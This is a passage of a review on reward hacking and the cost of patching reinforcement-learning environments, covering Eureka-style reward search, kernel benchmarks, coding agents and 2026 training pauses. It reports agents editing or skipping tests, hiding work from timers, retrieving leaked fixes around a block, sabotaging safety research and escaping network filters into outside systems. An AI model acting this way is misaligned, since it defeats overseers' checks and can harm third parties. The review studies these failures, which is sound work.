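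Many of the interviewees sell environments, so they have a commercial reason to emphasise how hard it is to make a secure one. Researchers at companies that train models raised the same concern, which makes it more credible, because their employers would benefit from cheaper environments. But 18 people can't represent an industry, particularly when readers don't know how Barber and Denain chose them.

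Barber and Denain also noted that reward hacking was still a top priority even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. They gave no measurements, so it isn't clear how large the improvement was or whether it reduced anyone's workload. A model that cheats less often should produce fewer bad rollouts to investigate, but designers would still have to check each new verifier because training could reinforce even a rare exploit.

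## Experiments in which language models write the reward function

Since 2023, researchers have tried to use language models for the trial and error of reward design. In *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023), GPT-4 wrote reward functions for simulated robots and revised them based on the results of training. People no longer wrote the reward code, but they still had to supply a separate score for judging the trained robots.

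### Eureka, step by step

Eureka's prompt to GPT-4 contains a description of the task, such as making a humanoid run as fast as possible, and part of the simulator's source code. A script cuts the code down to the lines that define what the robot observes and leaves out any existing reward function. GPT-4 then writes 16 reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains a policy on each program that runs and scores the policy with a fitness function $F$, which measures success at the task directly. For the humanoid, $F$ is the distance gained at each step.

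```
repeat 5 times, starting afresh each time:
    for rounds 1 to 5:
        GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions
        for each reward function that runs:
            train one policy on it
            score the policy with F
        give GPT-4 the round's best reward function
            and a summary of its training statistics
    keep the best reward function from any round
return the best of the 5
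```

The summary lists the fitness and the value of each reward term at intervals during training. In one humanoid run, the term for upright posture stayed at about 3.3, while the term for speed rose from about 1 to more than 200. GPT-4 rescaled both terms and added a penalty for using energy, and the fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37.

The summary comes with fixed advice for GPT-4, which is to rewrite the whole function if success stays near zero, to rescale, rewrite or drop a term that hardly changes, and to rescale a term that is much larger than the others. This advice is meant to help the robot learn and doesn't include looking for exploits. Eureka instead removes exploits when it selects among reward functions. Suppose a robot arm earned reward by flipping a brick that it should have stacked, as happened at DeepMind. A fitness function that counted stacked bricks would give that policy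 zero, and Eureka would discard the reward function without anyone having to find the cause.

Selection can also keep faulty code. In another published example, a robot hand had to turn an object, and GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for large angular velocities. Whenever the speed $\omega$ is above 5, the code subtracts $e^{-10(\omega-5)}$. Just above 5 the penalty is nearly 1, but at 6 it is less than 0.0001, so the fastest spinning is barely penalized. The fitness still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, and nothing in the loop would have detected the mistake.

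### The comparison with human-written rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot. Nine tasks came with Isaac Gym, a fast simulator made by NVIDIA, and 20 came from a benchmark in which two robot hands do things such as pour from a kettle or throw objects to each other. The main baseline was the reward function published by each task's designers. The team also trained policies on the fitness function alone and on rewards from an earlier method, Language to Rewards.

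Eureka did at least as well as the human reward on all nine Isaac tasks and on 15 of the other 20, for a total of 24 of 29, or 83%. The paper's summary describes this as outperforming human experts on 83% of the tasks, but the count includes ties.

The average gain was 52%, on a scale that compares each method with training on the fitness function alone:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{Eureka} - \text{fitness alone}}{|\text{human} - \text{fitness alone}|}$$

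A score of 1 means that Eureka matched the human reward. The scale can exaggerate small differences. If training on fitness alone succeeded 10% of the time, the human reward 12% and Eureka 20%, Eureka would score 5 for beating the human reward by eight percentage points. Some real scores were very large (one reward function for opening a cabinet reached 11.98), so the team limited every task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging.

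The team tested which parts of Eureka mattered by removing or replacing them one at a time. Removing the statistics on individual reward terms lowered the average score on the Isaac tasks by 28.6%. Writing 32 reward functions at once worked less well than writing 16 and then revising the best. With the weaker GPT-3.5, Eureka performed worse but still matched or beat the human rewards on most Isaac tasks. Starting from the human reward produced rewards that beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on every task the team tried.

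The quality of the human baselines depends on how much work went into them. Ma and colleagues describe them as expert reward engineering by active researchers, but don't say how many versions those researchers tried or how long they spent. A researcher with 20 tasks to publish may well stop at a reward that works tolerably. With the human reward for the kettle task, the robot succeeded only 11% of the time. That reward included a bonus for bringing the spout close to the bucket, but only when both hands were near their handles. In the training log, the left hand's distance from its handle averaged 0.88, above the cut-off of 0.7, so the robot probably seldom earned the bonus. One round of Eureka, starting from this reward, raised success to 91%. A designer who had trained 16 variations might have found an equally good fix.

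The training settings favoured the human-written rewards, because earlier developers had tuned the settings for those rewards. But Eureka could choose the best of up to 400 reward functions for each task, while the human side had one. The experiment therefore shows that a large automatic search can beat a published reward function, but not how many hours of human work the search replaces.

### What the search cost

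Five searches of five rounds, with 16 candidates in each round, come to 400 training runs per task, or 11,600 over the 29 tasks. The true number is somewhat lower because some candidate programs didn't run. The team also trained five policies on each final reward function to measure its performance.

Each search took less than a day on one machine with eight A100 GPUs, so it used less than 192 GPU-hours. Five searches used less than 960 GPU-hours, and all 29 tasks used less than about 28,000. A search used less than 2.4 GPU-hours per candidate reward function, and at that rate a person who tried four would use fewer than ten. Eureka replaces labour with computing, and it needs this little computing only because the simulator is fast.

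### What stays with people

The steps of a patching round, as the first section set them out, divide up like this:

| Step | What Eureka does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Scores every policy with $F$ | Write $F$, and watch for behaviour that it misses |
| Diagnosis | Has GPT-4 read the training statistics | Explain failures that the statistics don't show |
| Patch | Has GPT-4 write new reward functions | Correct $F$, the simulator or the task description |
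| Validation | Trains and scores a policy on each candidate | Check the final policy |
| Retraining | Uses the same runs as validation | Pay for the computing |

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes that Eureka refines reward functions automatically but cannot define good performance for itself. Someone had already written that definition for the 29 benchmark tasks, but a team with a new task would have to write its own, and usually a simulator as well.

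A fitness function can have loopholes of its own, and a wider search is more likely to find them. Suppose that 2% of candidate reward functions lead to a policy that exploits $F$ and outscores every policy that doesn't. If the candidates are independent, someone who tries four has about an 8% chance of producing such a policy, and a search that tries 80 has about an 80% chance. If the search produces any such policies, it will return one of them as the winner.

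The humanoid is a mild example because its fitness function rewards forward movement and ignores how the robot moves. Ma and colleagues made a second version by having a person describe the robot's faults to GPT-4 in ordinary language instead of giving it the statistics. They showed videos of both versions to 20 students who had not worked on the project. A large majority preferred the one trained with human feedback, even though it ran slightly slower.

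Task descriptions need checking too. In the official descriptions, which the team gave to GPT-4, the DoorCloseInward task is to open a closed door and the DoorOpenInward task is to close an open one. The fitness functions seem to follow the names, so the search selected for the opposite of what GPT-4 was told to do.

### Moving to a real robot

A policy that scores well in simulation may fail completely on hardware. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) used plain Eureka to train a four-legged robot to walk at 2 metres per second, but the real robot didn't move forward at all. Their explanation is that a simulated robot can often raise its score by straining its motors or moving unnaturally. The search therefore favours reward functions without safety terms.

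DrEureka adds safety instructions to the prompt, which for walking are to keep the torso steady, move the legs smoothly and keep the joints away from their limits. After the reward search, the software varies one physical property of the simulator at a time, such as friction or motor strength, and records the range over which the policy still works. GPT-4 uses these ranges to write 16 schemes for randomising the simulator, much as Jakobi did by hand in the 1990s, and the team trains new policies under each scheme.

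| Method | Speed (m/s) | Distance on a 5 m track (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed reward and randomisation | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Plain Eureka | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka's reward, no randomisation | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka, GPT-4 not given the tested ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 schemes | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best scheme | 1.83 | 5.00 |

Neither plain Eureka nor DrEureka's reward without randomisation varied the simulator's physics, so the safety instructions probably account for most of the difference between them. Randomisation made the robot faster, but only when GPT-4 had the feasible ranges. Without those ranges, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately tripped the robot's motor protection.

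Some of the instructions look like patches written in English. For a robot hand turning a cube, the prompt specifies a speed of about 0.25 radians per second, because the simulator sometimes reported extreme speeds. The prompt for balancing on a yoga ball includes a warning to GPT-4 that torque values will be large and recommends a scaling factor of 0.00001. Whoever wrote the prompts must have already known about these problems. The paper describes the process as free of human intervention, but it doesn't report how many drafts preceded the published prompts.

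Testing on the robot also takes people's time. DrEureka cannot predict which of its 16 schemes will work best, so Ma and colleagues tried them all on hardware. They report a running time of 3 hours, compared with 10 and 20 hours for two other ways of choosing the randomisation, but these figures are elapsed time rather than hours of work. The yoga ball task is better evidence that the method can save design work, because no earlier reward function existed for that task. The real robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory, attached to a person who could support it if it fell, and for more than four minutes outdoors.

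### Correcting the reward in ordinary language

People who can judge behaviour when they see it may not need to write a fitness function. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which reimplements 14 automated reward design methods in one framework called BIRD, describes two methods from 2023 that use human judgement instead.

Language to Rewards, by Yu and colleagues, uses one prompt to turn a request into a structured description of a movement, and another to turn the description into code that sets the weights of ready-made reward terms. A planning program then computes the robot's actions directly, so the person can watch, type a correction and see the new behaviour without waiting for a policy to train. But engineers have to prepare the description template and the reward terms for each kind of robot.

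Ma and colleagues built their own version of this method to compare with Eureka. They gave it terms modelled on the human rewards, which should have helped, and generated 16 reward functions in each of five runs. Their version did about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on complicated ones. Their example for the kettle task succeeded 7% of the time. They don't mention any typed corrections during these runs, so the experiment tests the ready-made terms without the human feedback.

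Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues, has the model write complete reward functions, as Eureka does. The model is given a simplified, hand-written outline of the environment, and gets error messages back until its code runs. The interactive version removes the need to write a fitness function, but a person has to watch a video of the trained robot in every round and say what to change. Eureka's version with human feedback requires the same work, and it tried only one reward function per round instead of the usual 16.

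### Where the method stands in 2026

The results with GPT-4 are now out of date. *RF-Agent* (2026), which presents a later method that arranges past reward functions in a search tree, reran Eureka with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, partly because GPT-4 was expensive. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to write the rewards. It gives the best current overview because it compares six published methods under the same conditions on 21 robot tasks.

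Five of the six methods trained 40 policies per search. REvolve, which keeps several populations of reward functions and combines members of each, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. No other method was consistently better than the rest. CARD, which trains only four policies, did worse, but by less than training a tenth as many policies would suggest. The team also tested 30 design features. Only four clearly helped, and all were simple, such as keeping the best version of a policy from partway through training.

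Computing costs varied a great deal with the task. Dividing the team's totals by the number of searches gives these averages, next to the upper limit for Eureka:

| Search | Policies trained | Average computing per search |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, 2023 | Up to 80 | Under 192 GPU-hours (A100) |
| Meta-World, robot arm, 2026 | 40 for most methods | About 5 hours on eight virtual CPUs |
| Assistax, care robots, 2026 | 40 | About 7.5 GPU-hours (H200) |
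| HumanoidBench, humanoids, 2026 | 40 | About 24 GPU-hours (H200) |

The tasks, processors and learning algorithms differ, so the table doesn't measure how much more efficient the method has become. The 2026 figures also exclude pilot runs and development. The language models used 2.2 billion tokens (the word fragments they read and write) across about 1,500 searches, or roughly 1.5 million per search.

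Other recent work uses smaller searches or builds on earlier human designs. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) ran a Eureka-style baseline with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using two rounds of two candidates to match the training budget of the methods it tested. *EvoNav* (2026), a method for robot navigation, starts from a simplified version of an existing reward function. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) replaces reward training with a language model that rewrites the robot's program after each attempt. This is faster and cheaper but gives lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from extensive training.

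The fitness function remains the weak point. On three of BIRD's four groups of tasks, the methods that used a score ranked their candidates by the **reference reward**, the reward function that comes with the benchmark. The language model never saw that function's code, but the search depended on it, so people had already done much of the work that the method is supposed to save.

The reference rewards could also be exploited. Two of the researchers watched video clips of trained policies and rated whether the robot did the task and whether it moved as they would expect. Of 67 policies for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The team then hand-wrote two simple programs, one that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned a similar reward. This shows that the fault lay in the reference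 reward, not the learning algorithm. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Across all the tasks, raters judged that the robot had done its task in 75 clips, and in 11 of those (15%) it had done so unnaturally. This is the closest thing in these papers to a measured rate of exploits in model-written rewards. The rate is rough because the team chose clips to cover a range of scores, and an odd gait isn't always an exploit.

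Some methods also try to automate the fitness function. RDA shows video frames to a model that can interpret images, which rates how far the robot got with the task. The BIRD team improved RDA with a few simple changes, and the improved version ranked above nearly all the methods that used the benchmark's score. But the judging model was least accurate on the best policies. Its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly twice the figure for human raters. Some camera angles also hid the relevant part of the scene, but the model still scored those clips. People found the problem by looking at the clips, and the team had to render them again.

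### Fewer rounds, or cheaper ones

In 2023, two rounds of 16 reward functions beat one round of 32, so feedback helped. BIRD repeated this kind of test on ten robot-arm tasks with Claude Opus 5 and a budget of 80 candidates. A single round of 80, with no feedback, did about as well as Eureka's original five rounds of 16, with a success rate 0.01 higher. With a budget of 16, the number of rounds made no difference on seven tasks, but several rounds worked better than one on the other three.

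A team with a strong model and plenty of computing power can therefore often replace successive rounds with parallel training, at least on tasks like these. Later rounds seem to add little because they mostly adjust the weights of existing terms. Over five rounds, the best reward function moved significantly closer to the reference reward in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, and significantly further away in 10.

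These are rounds within a search, with the fitness function fixed. If the winning policy exploits the fitness function, people have to correct it and start another search. Let $M$ be the number of versions of the fitness function that a project needs, $h_j$ the labour spent on version $j$, $n$ the number of policies trained per search and $t$ the computing for each policy. Then

$$\text{labour} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} h_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{computing} = M\,n\,t$$

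Automation removes the labour of writing a new reward function for each version. These experiments don't show that automation lowers $M$, and a wider search could raise $M$ by finding more exploits. None of the papers includes timings of people doing the same job by hand, so the hours saved are unknown.

Suppose a team needs three versions of its fitness function and spends two days on each, mainly finding and fixing exploits. For each version, it also tries four handwritten reward functions, at half a day each, to get the robot to learn. The reward work takes 12 days, half of them spent on the fitness function. If a language model writes the reward functions instead, only those six days remain. Exploits then dominate the team's reward work, although the team spends no more time on them than before.

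## What AI developers report from training language models

A language model that trains on coding tasks can edit files and run commands, often in the same container that later runs its tests, so it can sometimes change the code that scores it. A simulated robot can exploit errors in its physics engine but can't edit its fitness function, so the designers of coding agents have more to protect.

Most of the exploits that developers have reported since 2024 fall into five classes.

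| Class | What makes it possible | Typical patch |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the verifier | The agent can change the tests or the way they run | Run the tests where the agent can't reach them |
| Finding a leaked answer | The container or the internet holds a solution | Remove the solution or block access |
| Special-casing | The agent knows or can guess the test inputs | Use hidden or random inputs |
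| Distorting a measurement | The agent's program affects the timer or another instrument | Measure independently of the program |
| Misleading a judge | Another model decides the reward | Add checks, or rely on the judge less |

In the Roman-numeral task, an agent could edit the three tests, find an old copy of a finished converter, or print the three expected answers. If the reward also depended on speed, it could interfere with the timer. If another model judged the code, it could add comments claiming that the code was correct.

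In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and AJ (2025) argue that even simple coding environments are hard to get right. Unit tests, small automatic checks on a program, push a model towards passing them instead of writing good code. Patel and AJ add that engineers often learn about a bug in an environment only after the agent has found it.

### DeepSeek's preference for simple rules

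Developers can reduce patching work by choosing tasks whose verifiers leave little room for exploits. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for its model R1-Zero, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and following the required format. A program checked maths answers against known solutions and tested the model's code by running test cases.

DeepSeek decided against a learned reward model for these tasks. Such a model is a neural network trained on examples to predict which responses deserve a high score. DeepSeek had seen language models exploit these networks in large-scale training, and retraining the network would have taken a lot of computing and complicated the rest of the process. The decision avoided some rounds of patching but limited training to tasks with checkable answers, so R1-Zero was weaker at writing and answering open-ended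 questions.

For the next model, R1, DeepSeek also wanted to reward helpfulness, which has no simple test. It trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses. To guard against bias, it had an existing language model compare each pair four times, with the two responses in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear difference. It also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected responses similar overall, so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones.

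Despite these precautions, the reward kept rising during training with the helpfulness reward while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Limiting the number of steps takes little labour, since nobody has to work out which bias the model is exploiting. But the bias remains, and the model has fewer steps to learn from accurate preferences.

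DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language, because the model tended to mix English and Chinese. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance in a test on a smaller model. Mixing languages isn't clearly an exploit, since it may have helped the model reach correct answers. An overly strict patch can cause a similar loss, though DeepSeek accepted this one knowingly.

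DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero and R1, including 5,000 to create example responses. At the company's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, this cost $294,000. Training R1 alone took 41,000 GPU-hours, so repeating it once because of an exploit would have cost about $82,000. DeepSeek's cost table excludes its preparatory experiments with a smaller model and doesn't list any repeated runs separately.

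### Agents that altered or bypassed their tests

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Patel and AJ report that an outside evaluator found the model would edit the test file to make every test pass. Anthropic's system card, a document describing how the company tested the model, reported that the model also tended to return the values the tests expected instead of writing a general solution. Anthropic had made partial fixes before the release, but the behaviour persisted.

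For Claude 4, released three months later, Anthropic improved its training environments, made the reward signals clearer and monitored training for exploits. Anthropic reported in the system card that hard-coded answers fell by an average of 67% in Claude Opus 4 and 69% in Claude Sonnet 4, compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Since Anthropic made several changes, these figures don't show how much the improved environments contributed. Patel and AJ say the work took immense expertise, but they are outside analysts and give no figures for staff or time.

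*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes two flaws that OpenAI found in its own coding environments while training a reasoning model. One flaw let a program stop before all the tests had run, and the other let it skip tests. In both cases the agent could earn reward without solving the task.

The model could use these exploits across many tasks because the flaws were in how the environments ran tests, not in individual tests. OpenAI could therefore correct the shared testing setup instead of patching each task. This fits the earlier prediction that tasks with shared code need fewer patches per task. The account describes the flaws and their repair, but not the engineering hours or the amount of training that OpenAI had to repeat.

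Leaked answers in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, drew public attention in September 2025. The benchmark gives an agent a copy of a software project from before its programmers fixed a particular bug. A researcher at Meta reported that some copies still contained the project's later history, including the fix, and that several agents had looked there. The maintainers then removed the later history. Developers who had built training tasks the same way needed the same patch, which Reflection applied when it trained its Beam model.

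Deleting the history is easy for one task, but a team must then rebuild the container for every affected task. Software can do most of that work. Someone must also search old rollouts for agents that used the leak, so the team can decide which earlier results it can still trust.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that, late in reinforcement learning, began to get around the first patch by retrieving the missing history over the internet. The agent pursued the same aim by a method the patch didn't block, much as the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument predicts. The team responded by blocking commands that combined a network tool with a link to the project, and by telling the agent that it had tried something forbidden. The new rule could also block an agent that has a legitimate reason to download something from the project's site.

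When Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released its SWE-1.5 model in October 2025, it described a process called reward hardening, in which human experts deliberately look for ways to get round its verifiers. This can avoid wasting computing on a spoiled training run, but it requires skilled people's time, and the announcement doesn't include how many hours they spent.

### Two sudden jumps in reward

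Exploits also occur in projects with only one or two engineers. In his talk on the email assistant, Corbitt described two exploits from other projects.

In the first, a colleague was training a model to play Connections, a New York Times puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups of four. The model made little progress until about step 40, when the reward shot up and the colleague announced that the model had solved the game. It was actually putting every word in every group, and the verifier gave it a perfect score because nobody had written a check that each group contained only four words.

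In the second, Corbitt was training a model to write headlines for Hacker News, a site where readers vote on technology stories. A learned reward model predicted the number of votes. The headlines improved for about a thousand steps, and then the reward jumped at around step 1,200. The model had started giving every article the same headline, about Google laying off 80% of its workforce. Corbitt added a second model to check whether the article supported the headline, and the exploit stopped. He said the fix was easy once he had identified the problem.

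Detection and diagnosis were probably quick in both cases. The engineers knew when to look because the reward jumped, and they needed only a few rollouts to see what had happened. If a model had exaggerated its headlines slightly more with each update, the reward curve would have been smoother, and someone would have had to compare many headlines with their articles to notice. Stories about sudden exploits may therefore make detection sound easier than it usually is.

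### Rewarding programs for speed

The most detailed accounts of patching come from teams that train models to write GPU kernels. A GPU kernel is a small program that performs an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. Faster kernels make AI systems cheaper to run, and speed seems easy to measure. Many of these teams use KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. In each task, the model receives a working program written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and has to write a faster version in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming its processors. A verifier compares the outputs and times both programs.

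*KernelBench v0.1*, by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists several kinds of exploit. Some submissions call existing PyTorch routines instead of containing a new kernel, and others contain a new kernel but never use it. Some compute nothing and pass because the verifier reads the reference program's output from the same area of memory. Others do their work where the timer doesn't measure it.

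Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, encountered this last exploit early in training. Of the 250 programs their model produced, 82 (32.8%) used it, and the average speedup appeared to be 18-fold. The team found that prompt instructions could not solve the problem, so they changed the timer to wait for all of a program's work to finish. The final model made programs 3.12 times faster on average, with a median of 1.42. The two averages come from different stages of training, but a team that trusted the first could have badly misjudged its progress.

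| Exploit | How it came to light | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Doing work outside the timer's view | The team's initial training | The timer waits for all the work |
| Putting off the computation until after timing | Reports from users on GitHub | Five checks that a real result exists before timing stops |
| Shrinking the problem | The team's initial training | The prompt forbids changes to the problem's size |
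| Reusing stored results | The team's initial training | The prompt forbids reuse |

The stored results were usually wrong for the new input. A few got through because the verifier accepted small differences from the correct output.

Outside users found the second exploit, which the developers had missed. DeepReinforce's online summary, *CUDA-L1*, lists three categories of exploit and the paper lists four, so the users' report probably led the team to add one. As in ordinary software testing, the number of known exploits depends partly on how many people have looked for them.

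Li and colleagues also added defences that didn't depend on knowing the exploit in advance. Whenever the reward rose sharply, a second model checked the program for signs of cheating, using the three most similar cases from a database of past exploits. The team updated the database after each discovery, so work on one exploit could make the next one easier to detect.

Another defence limited how much any one program could influence training:

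$$r_{\text{smooth}} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},\,-1.5,\,1.5\right)$$

Here $r$ is the program's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. The clip function replaces anything above 1.5 with 1.5 and anything below −1.5 with −1.5. If the mean speedup is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, an honest program with a speedup of 1.6 gets a smoothed reward of 1. A false speedup of 18 gets 1.5 instead of the 42 it would get without clipping.

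The limit also affects legitimate speedups. In one KernelBench task, the model achieved a real 64-fold speedup by replacing a full matrix multiplication with a much simpler calculation. Under the same assumptions, that program would also get 1.5, so the model would still learn from it, but no more than from a program with a 1.8-fold speedup.

Li and colleagues don't report hours of labour, though they note that such exploits often require careful human inspection. Their measurement times give some idea of the computing required. In the final evaluation, each task took 20 minutes, so retiming all 250 programs after a change to the verifier would take about 83 GPU-hours, not counting any retraining. During training, each candidate took 30 minutes on its own GPU. Most of that time went on averaging out random variation in speed, which would be necessary even if no model ever cheated. The team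 also checked correctness on 1,000 random inputs because it had found the usual five insufficient.

### When the intended task is too hard

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model on 180 KernelBench tasks. A correct kernel earned

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}$$

where $T_{\text{baseline}}$ is the running time of the PyTorch program and $T_{\text{kernel}}$ is that of the new kernel. An incorrect kernel earned nothing. Under this formula, a correct kernel that takes twice as long as PyTorch earns 0.8. A copy of the PyTorch program earns about 1.3, because it is correct and just as fast. Copying therefore pays better than writing a slow but honest kernel.

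The team's early experiments used a small model that often copied the reference program in one way or another. The training algorithm made this worse. It gives each attempt an **advantage**, which measures how much better the attempt did than others at the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one of 16 attempts copies the reference and earns 1.3 while the other 15 earn nothing, the copy has an advantage of about 3.9. If seven honest kernels also earn 1.3, the copy's advantage is only 1. An exploit therefore influences training most when the model can hardly do the intended task.

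Baronio and colleagues switched to a model with 32 billion parameters, which could write correct kernels more often but also exploited the reward in a subtler way. In tasks that combined several operations, it wrote new code for the easy ones and left the operation most worth improving in PyTorch. The team then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators. This stopped the exploit, but it could also reject a good program that leaves one well-optimised operation in PyTorch.

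They had also tried rewarding kernels that compiled or ran, to help the model learn, but dropped those rewards because the model then produced kernels that compiled but didn't necessarily give correct results. In experiments with a planted exploit, Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) similarly found that a constraint incompatible with the exploit could make the exploit spread more, because the constraint made the intended task harder.

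Switching to a stronger model doesn't require engineers to find every loophole, but every later run takes more computing. The team made the switch and widened the range of tasks partly because the reward had soon stopped rising with a 14-billion-parameter model and only easy tasks. Any division of the extra computing between addressing exploits and addressing ordinary learning problems would therefore be arbitrary.

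*CUDA Agent* (2026) describes a system that prevented the model from changing the scoring scripts or falling back on PyTorch's standard functions. It also synchronised and repeated the timings, checked each answer on five random inputs, and gave the agent no web search. Several of these measures address exploits that earlier teams had met, but Li and colleagues had already found that five inputs were too few.

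### The cost of leaving an exploit open

Developers have to patch exploits because they inflate the training score and divert training from the task. While a third of the programs in CUDA-L1 were gaining reward by exploiting the timer, training reinforced evading measurement as well as writing faster code.

Reward hacking can also cause problems outside the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about possible exploits, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments that they knew to be vulnerable. Once the model had learned to exploit them, they tested whether it would also behave badly on unrelated tasks.

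The model began to misbehave more often on those tasks, although nobody had rewarded it for this. In one test using the code for a safety research project, the model tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. **Emergent misalignment** is harmful behaviour that spreads in this way from a narrow kind of training.

The result makes small exploits more worrying, because an exploit in a practice task that users never see could still change the model's behaviour more widely. If it does, a developer deciding whether to leave it open has to consider later testing, further training and possible harm to users. But the experiment deliberately made exploits easy to learn, so it doesn't show how likely one overlooked bug is to have this effect.

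MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a quicker, partial remedy. When the training prompt told the model that exploiting the task was acceptable, the model still cheated but misbehaved much less in other situations. A developer could add such a sentence in minutes. Doing so would reduce the spread of bad behaviour but would not repair the verifier, so the model would still learn less about the intended task.

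Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied the effect outside Anthropic in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They published their code and some of their trained models. They claim only a partial reproduction, but an independent study still matters because outsiders can't inspect the production environments in the original experiment.

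### The interruptions of 2026

In the summer of 2026, security incidents stopped some training. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, covering the training meant to prepare them for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

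Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also reassigned about 150 engineers.

OpenAI interrupted its work again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

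Much of this was containment (keeping an agent from reaching systems outside its environment) rather than patching. A company needs containment even if its verifiers are perfect, because an agent could damage an outside system while honestly pursuing its task. Investigating a break-in and securing a network are also different jobs from rewriting a test.

Containing agents and closing exploits overlap. If an agent can ask an outside chatbot for the answer, blocking the connection does both, as did the Qwen Team's block on downloading a project's history. When the July agents tried to learn how their scorer worked, the designers had reason to examine both the network and the scoring.

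The 150 engineers are the largest labour figure in any of these accounts. Assuming each spent four weeks on the work, the total would be 600 engineer-weeks, but the number of people doesn't show how many were repairing rewards. The pauses are periods of elapsed time, so they don't measure labour either. During a two-week pause, engineers might spend every day on safeguards or do mostly unrelated work, and the processors might run something else.

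### Other work in the same projects

Several of these accounts describe a good deal of work unrelated to exploits. Baronio and colleagues had to keep long conversations within the model's memory limit and decide how to reward an early attempt that led to a better one later. Their model also began to produce nonsense when training ran too long. Its reasoning normally began with "Okay," and they noticed odd variations about 15 steps before the nonsense appeared. A standard penalty slowed learning without solving the problem, but two other changes delayed the nonsense until about step 100.

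Exploits were one of several problems in that project, and the paper gives more space to getting the model to learn. That doesn't show how long each problem took, but given the range of problems, it is risky to assume that exploits took most of the engineering time.

Patel and AJ list more work of this kind. An environment must respond quickly, recover from crashes and handle many rollouts at once. Agents that use a web browser run into unpredictable security checks, and an engineer may have to find out why a rollout failed. Patel and AJ believe that reinforcement learning needs much larger engineering teams than the earlier stage of training on text. However, these demands could explain much of the difference in team size even if no model found an exploit.

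Corbitt's email project is the only one here with a total engineering time. It took about a week for an engineer who had experience with reinforcement learning. The work included building search tools for a large collection of real emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company. A language model wrote questions and answers from batches of 20 emails, and the team filtered out unrealistic questions. They also adjusted the judging model and added about eight small rewards, including one for using fewer steps.

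Corbitt recommended getting an untrained model to work in the environment first, so that engineers can fix broken tools before training makes the cause of a failure harder to find. He reported no exploit in the email project. Any time spent on exploits there must have been part of the week, but he didn't break the week down by task in the talk.

Developers also choose what to disclose. A company has more reason to publish an exploit it has fixed, especially if the new model cheats less than the old one, than to describe a flaw it couldn't repair. Kernel researchers have to explain false speedups because other people can run their programs, but outsiders usually can't check a company's private environments. Outside users or evaluators found the test editing in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the delayed computation in CUDA-L1, and a researcher at another company reported the SWE-bench leak. The developers'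 lists are therefore probably incomplete, and the missing cases could be trivial bugs that took minutes or failures that took weeks.

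## Experiments in automatic repair of training environments

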